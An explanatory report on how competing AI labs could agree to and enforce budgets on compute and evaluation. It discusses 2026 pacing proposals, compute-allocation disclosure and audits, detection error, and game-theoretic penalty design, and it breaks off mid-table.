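# Enforcing compute and evaluation budgets among competing AI labs

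## What would competing AI labs agree to limit, and why would the agreement need enforcing?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, staff and the technical lead. In 2026 the heads of several labs called publicly for a slower pace. One way to slow down is for labs to agree on budgets that limit how much computing each may use to make its models more capable, or how much testing each may do with a benchmark or outside evaluator that they all rely on. Someone would then have to enforce the budgets. A regulator or another body with authority could penalise a lab that broke the agreement, or the other labs, which are its commercial rivals, could do so themselves.

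Most of the proposals concern compute, the computing work that goes into training, testing and running models. Engineers count it in operations (single arithmetic steps, usually written FLOP) or in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, capabilities R&D (the research and training that make models more capable), and safety research, which includes testing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the three shares as summing to one, so any compute that a lab moves into capabilities R&D must come from serving customers or from safety research.

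### Four kinds of budget

A budget commitment is a promise to keep the use of a resource below a ceiling, or above a floor, for a stated period. The simplest version caps the compute used in any single training run. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement with such a cap. According to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10²². The cap would not limit the number of runs, so a lab could comply and still use more compute for research every month.

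A ceiling on the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D closes that gap. A lab with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a 25% ceiling would let it use 18 million of them for capabilities R&D.

How much would such a ceiling slow things down? Less than one might expect, if the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is roughly right. The model covers the stretch from an AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. Labs start with half their compute in capabilities R&D, and the stretch takes 18 months. The pace at any given level of capability depends on the square root of research compute, so halving the research share cuts the pace by about 29%. Total compute also doubles every six months, which means that a lab on half its old share is back to its old quantity of research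 compute half a year later. With a constant research share x, the length of the stretch in months, T, satisfies

√x · (2^(T/12) − 1) = constant.

Setting T = 18 months at x = 0.5 fixes the constant, and x = 0.25 then gives T ≈ 22 months, so halving the research share adds about four months. The exact figure depends on the calibration, especially the square root. The more robust conclusion is that a fixed share of a fast-growing total also grows fast.

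Floors limit capabilities R&D indirectly, by reserving minimum shares of compute for other uses. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives example floors of 70% for external inference, meaning compute that runs models for outside users, and 25% for safety work. If both percentages apply to a lab's total compute, at most 5% remains for capabilities R&D and everything else.

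A rule that at least 70% of a lab's compute must serve outside users would be very far from current practice. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, perhaps another 7% went to free access, and at least 66% or so went to training, research and internal use. These figures are partly estimates, and they measure spending rather than chip-hours. Still, the rule would require Anthropic to about double the share that reaches outside users.

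The fourth kind of commitment is an evaluation budget, which limits tests, submissions or evaluator hours. For example, four labs could share an outside evaluator that has 800 staff hours a quarter, with each lab allowed to book 200. Or they could share a benchmark with hidden questions, with each lab allowed to submit two models a month.

### What the labs share

Evaluator hours are limited, so if one of those four labs takes 350, the other three have 450 left between them. A benchmark's secrecy also wears away with use, though less visibly. A developer learns a little about the hidden questions from each score, and a lab that tests thirty versions of a model and keeps the best has partly fitted its model to the test. After enough of this, the benchmark stops measuring ability for anyone. Evaluator hours and benchmark secrecy are both what economists call common-pool resources, meaning that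 one party's use leaves less for the rest and it is hard to keep anyone out.

A lab that runs a forbidden experiment on its own chips takes no chip-hours from its rivals, but it adds to a risk they all share, that racing will produce a model that escapes its developer's control or that criminals put to use. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat such harm as a negative externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the company that caused it, and they expect companies to underinvest in preventing it for that reason. This matters for enforcement because labs can count the hours they lose when another lab overuses a shared evaluator, whereas a lab that exceeds its budget for capabilities R&D slightly increases the danger for everyone without causing any rival a loss it can measure.

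### Why each lab gains by going over

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive to exceed an agreed ceiling. Two labs each earn 10 if both keep to the ceiling. A lab that exceeds it alone gets a better model sooner and takes business worth 4 from its rival. Each breach also adds to the shared risk, at a cost of 3 to each lab.

| | Lab B keeps the limit | Lab B exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
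| **Lab A keeps the limit** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **Lab A exceeds the limit** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by exceeding the limit whether B keeps it (11 against 10) or exceeds it (4 against 3). B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both exceed the limit and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by keeping it. More generally, let g be the business that a lone breach wins and h the harm that one breach does to each lab. A lab does better by exceeding the limit whenever g is larger than h, but if both labs exceed it, the gains cancel and each is worse off by 2h.

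Four of the five factors that Askell and colleagues list as favouring cooperation change the payoffs in the table. High shared upside raises the 10s, and low exposure raises the 3 that a lab gets if it complies while its rival cheats. Low advantage lowers the 11, and heavy shared downside lowers the 4s. The fifth factor is trust, each lab's estimate of what the other will do. Trust alone wouldn't sustain the agreement here, because A gains by cheating even when it is sure its rival will comply.

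Whether real labs face this situation depends on whether g is larger than h, and labs may disagree about that. A lab that expects its own breach to do it more harm than good will keep the limit even if nobody is watching. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that the people who run companies care about more than profit. A floor on compute for serving customers has a further advantage for labs. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so a lab that obeyed such a floor could at least sell the compute it diverted from research.

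The labs' behaviour in 2026 nonetheless seems to fit the table better than its alternatives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the lab employees who petitioned for a slowdown that July explicitly acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI wrote that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended in November that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, while committing his own company to 14. He said that the 14 days might grow and that even a short delay was useful. Doing alone a fraction of what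 it recommends for everyone is roughly what the table predicts of a lab that can sustain some restraint without the others, but not the full amount.

A sanction changes the table by lowering what a lab gets when it exceeds the limit. In this example, a penalty worth more than 1 would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. A formal sanction is a penalty that an authorized body imposes under written rules. A regulator might fine a lab a stated sum for every million chip-hours above its ceiling. A peer sanction is a penalty that one party to the agreement decides on its own to impose on another. A lab might stop sharing its security findings with a rival that it believes has cheated.

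### The proposals of 2026

The public debate took off on 28 July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from lab employees. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. A day later, the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the number at 1,224 and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described this as asking for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories proposed no ceiling. They wrote of an "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece,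 2026).

The AI Futures proposals followed on 5 August and were much more concrete, although Lifland and colleagues called them tentative and said they had spent "the better part of a week" on them. They set out four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause, which a 100% floor for external inference could enforce;
- the 70% and 25% floors;
- a rule that labs may automate AI research only with older models, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier;
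- a ceiling on the risk that each lab may run, with outside assessors to estimate it.

An obvious weakness of the safety floor is that a lab can relabel capabilities R&D as safety work. Even honest labs would struggle to separate the two, since, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out, legitimate safety research can itself advance capability. Under Lifland and colleagues' proposal, auditors would check that the lab publishes all the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety. A lab would have little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research if its rivals could read the results. The government would also measure capabilities directly and adjust the floors if progress ran faster than intended. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a related scheme that would take effect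 once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Labs would then get incentives to move resources from that research to other uses, such as serving users.

Both of these are plans for governments. An agreement among the labs themselves entered the debate on 12 September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) laid out three steps. In the first, each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work; Anthropic committed to this on its own. In the second, labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third extends coordination to authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. A compute budget would belong in the second step. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that step could cover the amount of training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve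 AI, and notes Amodei's remark that some of this would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Amodei didn't want to wait for legislation, however, and wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

As of early December 2026, no lab had announced a binding compute budget shared with other labs. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that labs agree on shared limits on how capable their systems may become, but Constantin observed that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, and described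 Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily. Those measures, the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run, apply only to Anthropic, which can drop them at any time.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems that are far more capable than people to pursue the goals their developers intend. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites the pledge as a forerunner of the pacing proposals. It set a minimum for safety work, but OpenAI alone made the commitment, to the public, and attached no auditor, yearly schedule or penalty.

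The floor was also lower than it sounds, because 20% of the compute secured "to date" is a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share of the total as the lab grows. If the lab's compute doubles every six months, an amount that starts at 20% of the total falls to 1.25% after two years.

OpenAI seems not to have delivered even that. Jan Leike, who co-led the team meant to receive the compute, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough of it. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Outsiders had to rely on Leike's statement and anonymous sources because OpenAI had never promised to publish how it allocated its compute.

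## How could a breach of a compute budget be detected and proved?

OpenAI never published a breakdown of how it divides its compute. Labs that shared a budget would need such a breakdown from one another, and some reason to believe it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system meant to supply both, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). Each lab would regularly publish the share of its compute that went to each use, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

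### From chip logs to a published share

A lab would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips, because the same chips can be used for different kinds of work. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as running its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so a machine's location doesn't show what it is used for. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the lab would also record the code and the datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it would record which model was used and how much text it processed, and keep the transcript unless the customer's terms forbid that. AI agents can start jobs themselves, so each research entry would also identify the agent that launched the job and anything the job then launched. An auditor could then trace a training run back to the coding assistant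 that started it.

The lab then has to add up hours from different chips. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which do different amounts of work in an hour. Dean and Larsen would convert everything to one unit, such as the equivalent of an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The conversion rate can change the measured share of compute. Suppose a lab has 60,000 H100s and 40,000 newer chips, and its capabilities R&D occupies 13,300 of the newer ones. If a newer chip counts as two H100s, capabilities R&D takes 19% of the total. If it counts as three, the share is 22%, even though the lab is using its chips in the same way. Both rates might be defensible, since a new chip can be twice as fast as an old one at one task and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their rates. It would be better for an agreement to fix the rates before the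 period starts, when nobody knows yet whom they will favour.

The next and hardest step is to sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else. Dean and Larsen suggest using a mixture of AI classifiers and human judgement. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, making and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any use of models inside the lab to support these activities. For example, a researcher who asks an internal assistant to debug a training run is using capabilities compute.

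They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter much as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from work on the permitted side. That seems right for designing an agreement, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to punish a lab under one, because the penalty may depend on which side of the line a particular project falls. The broad definition leaves less room for relabelling, but it would also count honest safety research against the ceiling if that research makes models more useful.

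The lab must also estimate how much of its compute sat idle, including spare machines, machines that were down and new racks not yet in use. If 7% of a lab's compute is idle, capabilities R&D that takes 19% of all its compute takes 20.4% of the compute actually in use. The lab would therefore meet a 20% ceiling measured against all its compute but exceed one measured against compute in use.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give these figures for an imaginary lab before and after it slows down:

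| Use of compute | Before pacing | After pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column resembles Anthropic's real spending in the first half of 2026. To reach the second column, the lab would shift about 45% of its total compute out of capabilities R&D, most of it to customers. (The published figures add up to a point or two less than 100%.) Some of the compute that serves customers, 2% of the total before pacing, also produces data that the lab later trains on. The proposal's headline shares for capabilities, 66% and 20%, seem to include this compute. A lab that reports 19% could therefore be at 20% once this compute is counted, so an agreement would have to specify whether to count it.

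Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving their successors faster and faster) by a year. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

The lab would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates, an estimate of its error, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives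 and boards would then check the numbers more carefully themselves, for fear of signing something untrue.

### What an audit can miss

The last check is an audit. Dean and Larsen argue that the baseline version isn't robust enough to verify an agreement that really slowed labs down, because such an agreement would give labs strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error in the disclosed allocation to about 6%, even if labs tried hard to mislead them. That figure is their own estimate, which they support with arguments rather than trial audits of real labs.

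Dean and Larsen worry most about two kinds of misreporting: outside compute, which is work that benefits the lab but runs on machines its database doesn't cover, and misclassification, where capabilities work is logged under another heading. Both can happen without an outright lie. A team leader who knows the lab is near its ceiling may give a borderline project the benefit of the doubt, and many such decisions add up. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the lab isn't doing either. They also mention deliberate deception by executives and schemes within the company that its leaders don't know about.

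The random sample of projects should detect misclassification fairly well, at least when the amount is large. Suppose that 3 of the imaginary lab's 11 points under "other R&D" after pacing are really capabilities work. If the lab draws 30 times from that category in proportion to compute, about eight draws will land on mislabelled work, and the chance that none does is less than one in 10,000. If only 0.3 points are mislabelled, the chance that at least one draw lands on them is still about 56%. These figures are upper limits on detection, because somebody still has to recognise the mislabelled work from a description that the lab wrote itself.

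Sampling the database can't detect the use of outside compute, because jobs run there were never entered in it. An auditor would instead have to compare the hours in the log with the capacity that the lab owns, rents or has under contract. Even this would miss work that another company does for the lab on its own account.

### Why operations are easier to count than purposes

An agreement wouldn't have to classify work by purpose if it limited a quantity that is measured the same way for all work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI proposal, would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections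 and intelligence work, and would follow new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

A limit on chips also limits operations, because each chip can perform only so many per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored group could therefore complete a run that should have been monitored, but a forbidden run would take so long that the result would probably be obsolete. A large lab with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month, and this estimate doesn't depend on the accuracy of the lab's log.

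It is easier to prove how much compute a lab used than what it used the compute for. The number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran set a ceiling on the total, and an inspector can establish all three without understanding the research. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists measurability among the properties that make compute suitable for verification, along with the small number of companies that have enough of it to matter. The purpose of a run leaves no such physical trace. Training a model to find errors in computer code might produce a better safety monitor or a better programmer, and may well produce both. Two honest experts could read the complete log of that run and disagree about whether it counts as safety research.

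Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with research. Their agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could make models more capable without a large training run. To check compliance, they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They are somewhat reassured that, as they estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used approved methods.

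AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about on-site inspection, and compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to taking off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing. That may be true of a huge run, but it is much harder to defend for a breach that consists of moving 3% of a lab's compute from one legitimate activity to another. Tools that would let distrustful parties check chip use without reading each other's work are at an early stage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya outlines one that could be added to existing hardware, but presents it as a working draft and asks engineers to point out its flaws.

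A limit on total compute may fail to restrain what the parties care about. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways training thresholds can miss a capable model. A developer can train an existing model further, use an old model to teach a new one, enlarge a trained model, or spend more compute when the model answers questions. In each case, the number of operations in the final training run understates the compute that went into the result.

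METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. A limit on the size of training runs wouldn't obviously have prevented it. A ceiling on capabilities R&D at least covers the use of AI in research, since it includes the compute for internal AI assistants.

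The floor for external inference that Lifland and colleagues suggest lies in between. It depends on what the compute is used for, but customers outside the lab keep bills and usage records that an auditor can compare with the lab's log.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Somebody still has to look at the records, and embedded evaluators are obvious candidates. These are outsiders with employee-like access, and Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would have them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise of independent outside review.

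On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrowly scoped work and needs approval to publish.

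In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it can't share with the public, and offers evaluators deep access instead. VCAD would have labs publish the shares, so Anthropic would presumably have to give up some of this secrecy. A compromise might be for evaluators to read the full logs and publish only the share, the error and whether the lab had kept to its ceiling. This would also keep most trade secrets from rivals.

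The other labs would then have to accept a verdict without seeing much of the evidence. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are in a similar position. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the study had begun well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons would also apply to detailed logs of research compute.

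OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see material such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their assignments concern alignment and safeguards, and none is an audit of compute. The assignments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

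Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but agrees that it falls well short of the pledge. He also quotes a rule that would matter a great deal in a dispute about compute. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo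 may say if OpenAI declines to confirm.

An auditor of a compute budget would want both informal remarks from staff and a log of compute use. If an engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that a large "safety" project is really preparation for the next model, the remark is only a lead, and the evaluator needs the log to turn it into evidence. But a log entry with a harmless label attracts no attention until somebody hears such a remark. The assessors at OpenAI currently have limited access to staff remarks and no assignment to look for evidence in the log.

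Evaluators may also lack independence, because the labs choose them and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying directly for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess. If several labs shared a budget, the obvious remedy would be to appoint and pay one auditor jointly.

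### A reported 19% and an audited 22%

Suppose that labs have agreed to use at most 20% of their compute for capabilities R&D. One lab has 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 33.6 million chip-hours over two weeks, so it may use 6.72 million on capabilities R&D. It reports 19%, or about 6.38 million. The auditor finds 22%, or about 7.39 million. Has the lab broken the agreement?

An audit finding of 22% proves a breach of the 20% limit only if the audit's margin of error is less than 2 percentage points. Whether Dean and Larsen's "about 6%" is small enough depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six points of the lab's total compute, the true share is between 16% and 28%, and an audit would have to find more than 26% to prove a breach. If it means 6% of the audited share, the margin is 1.3 points, so the true share is at least 20.7% and the lab is in breach.

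A lab has no motive to hide compute that would lower its capabilities share, so hidden compute would almost always put the true figure above the audited one. The possibility of hidden compute is therefore a reason to doubt a lab audited at 18%, which might be at 24%, but it is no defence for a lab audited at 22%. Conversion rates and borderline projects can move the figure either way, so a lab that disputes a finding will presumably argue about those.

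Because the audits are so frequent, random error would also produce repeated false positives, meaning findings of breach against a lab that complied. If audit results have a standard deviation of 2 points around the true share, a lab that uses exactly 20% will show 22% or more in about one audit out of six. With 26 audits a year, that means about four false positives. With a standard deviation of 1 point, there would be about three in five years. Averaging over four periods would halve the random error, but the finding could then come up to two months after the breach began. Delay, like a low chance of detection, raises the penalty needed to deter a breach. Averaging also wouldn't correct a mistake the auditor made every time, such as using the wrong conversion rate.

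But the auditor may not need any of these statistics. The lab has reported 19%, so if nobody disputes the total, the auditor only has to show that identifiable jobs not counted in that figure used more than one further percentage point, or 336,000 chip-hours. For example, if the lab logged a training run of 600,000 chip-hours as safety work, but the code and datasets show that it trained the next commercial model, the true share is at least 20.8% and the lab has broken its commitment.

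The case is harder if the missing three points come from a project that taught models to explain their reasoning and also made them somewhat better at mathematics. Dean and Larsen's definition counts any positive effect on capabilities, so the lab is over the ceiling. But the lab could reply in good faith that it ran the project for safety and that the gain was trivial. Everyone may already agree on the chip-hours, so more precise measurement wouldn't settle the dispute. The parties would need a ruling on such projects before the work starts, or an arbiter whose reading of the definition they have agreed to accept.

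## How large must a penalty be to deter a lab in a race?

Suppose the labs agree on an arbiter that can penalise a lab for exceeding its ceiling. The penalty will deter a lab only if the lab expects to lose more from it than G, the lab's gain from the extra research minus the harm to itself. In the two-lab example, G was 4 − 3 = 1.

Let p be the chance that an audit exposes a breach, and F the size of the penalty. A lab that goes over its ceiling gains G and expects to lose pF. A lab that stays under it also has something to lose, because audits sometimes produce false positives. If q is the chance of a false positive, the compliant lab expects to lose qF. Compliance therefore pays when

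(p − q)F ≥ G.

For example, suppose a breach gains a lab $2 billion, audits expose half of all breaches, and 5% of audits of compliant labs wrongly find one. A breach then raises the chance of a penalty by 45 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least $2 billion / 0.45, or about $4.4 billion. Without false positives, $4 billion would be enough.

False positives matter more when breaches are hard to detect. If audits exposed only 10% of breaches, the penalty would have to be $40 billion, and a compliant lab would expect to lose 5% of that to false positives at every audit. That is $2 billion, as much as the lab would gain from a breach. No sensible lab would sign such an agreement, which limits how far a bigger penalty can make up for poor detection.

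An auditor can protect honest labs by requiring a wider margin before declaring a breach, but will then miss more real breaches. In the earlier case, with a 20% ceiling and a standard deviation of 2 points, suppose a cheating lab uses 24%. If the auditor declares a breach at 22%, the chance of catching the cheating lab (p) is 84%, and the chance of wrongly penalizing an honest lab at exactly 20% (q) is 16%. The penalty must be $2.9 billion to deter cheating, and the honest lab expects to lose about $470 million per audit. If the auditor waits for 24%, p falls to 50% and q to about 2%. The penalty must rise to $4.2 billion, but the honest lab's expected loss falls to about $95 million. Honest labs should therefore prefer the wider margin, even though it requires a larger penalty.

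The penalty should also grow with the size of the breach. Under a flat penalty, a lab that has decided to exceed its ceiling by one point may as well exceed it by ten.

Delay makes any penalty less effective. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. If the penalty comes L periods after the breach, the condition becomes δ^L(p − q)F ≥ G. With δ = 0.9 and a delay of six periods, the $4.4 billion penalty has to rise to $8.4 billion.

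### Ending the agreement as a penalty

Labs that police one another can't impose statutory fines, but they can stop complying with the agreement themselves. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes the economist James Friedman's version of this threat. Firms that have agreed to restrict output go back to competing for good as soon as the market price suggests somebody has cheated.

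Whether the threat works depends on three payoffs. In each period, a lab earns c while everyone cooperates, t while it breaches the agreement and the others still comply, and d after the agreement has broken down, with t > c > d. A lab can cheat for L periods before the others find out and stop complying.

A lab that always complies earns c in every period, which is worth c/(1 − δ) today. A lab that cheats earns t for L periods and d ever after, which is worth

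[t(1 − δ^L) + dδ^L]/(1 − δ).

Compliance is worth at least as much when c ≥ t − δ^L(t − d), which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (t − c)/(t − d).

The numerator on the right is the income that cheating adds per period while it lasts, and the denominator is how much the cheating lab's income falls once the other labs react.

If t = 5, c = 3, d = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4 = 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the threat deters a lab only if the others find out within six periods. If a period is a quarter, they have a year and a half, so the two-week disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would be more than fast enough for anything that appears in a lab's log. But auditors might take years to find work on outside compute, so the threat might not deter it.

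The size of this penalty depends on how much better off the labs are under the agreement than without it, so nobody can choose it. If breakdown would leave each lab with 2.5 instead of 1, the right-hand side would rise to 0.8, and the others would have to discover the breach within two periods. The threat of ending an agreement is therefore weak when its members gain little from it.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

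Friedman's threat is permanent, which is a serious drawback when audits make mistakes. If there is a 5% chance of a false positive in each period, an agreement that ends at the first finding of a violation will last 20 periods on average, even if no lab ever breaks it.

Green and Porter studied a temporary punishment instead. In their model, firms selling identical products agree to limit output, but none can see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak. They therefore agree that whenever the price drops below a set trigger price, they will all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then return to limiting output. The agreement holds if the added risk of setting off one of these price wars exactly offsets a firm's gain from producing slightly more.

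Green and Porter conclude that if the scheme works, "no firm ever defects from the cartel". Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm then knows that weak demand caused the low price, because it can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat. The firms fight the price war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable from then on if they let a low price pass, and because a firm that held back alone during the war would lose money.

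In the numerical example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each price war lasts ten weeks. A price war therefore starts about once a year, and the firms spend roughly a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none of them has cheated. These figures are close to those Porter estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

The same reasoning gives a minimum length for a suspension among labs. Take the payoffs above, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. If F is now the value that a lab loses when a suspension starts, a one-period breach doesn't pay when

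δ(p − q)F ≥ t − c,

which here means that F must be at least 4.9. A suspension of three periods costs each lab about 4.8 and just fails to deter. Four periods cost about 6.0, which is enough. Labs that never cheat would then spend an average of 20 periods under the agreement followed by four in suspension, or a sixth of their time.

For a compute budget, that sixth would be a bad outcome in itself. A price war at least gives customers lower prices, whereas labs that suspend a ceiling on capabilities R&D go back to the racing that the agreement was supposed to prevent. The firms in Green and Porter's model have to punish everyone because, even if they suspected one firm, they could not single it out. An audit identifies a particular lab, so labs could penalise that lab and leave the ceiling in place for the rest. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study collusion among firms whose quantities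 are public and whose prices are private, which is closer to the situation of labs that publish their compute shares.

Green and Porter point out that firms with imperfect information do best by giving up some profit in normal times, so that price wars are rarer and shorter. Labs might similarly prefer a looser ceiling that they rarely have to enforce over a strict one that causes constant disputes.

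### When the race might end

The calculations so far assume that the labs expect to deal with one another indefinitely. If they all knew in advance which period was the last, the threat of withdrawing cooperation would no longer deter cheating. Every lab would cheat in the last period, because there would be no later cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they would have no future cooperation to protect in the period before, so they would cheat then too, and so on back to the first period.

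It is more realistic to suppose that the race may end at any time, for instance because one lab builds a system that its rivals can no longer catch. Let e be the chance of this in each period. If cooperation has no value afterwards, a lab discounts the next period by δ(1 − e) instead of δ. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, the longest delay that still deters shrinks quickly:

| Chance that the race ends in each period | Discount factor after allowing for it | Longest delay that still deters |
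|---|---|---|
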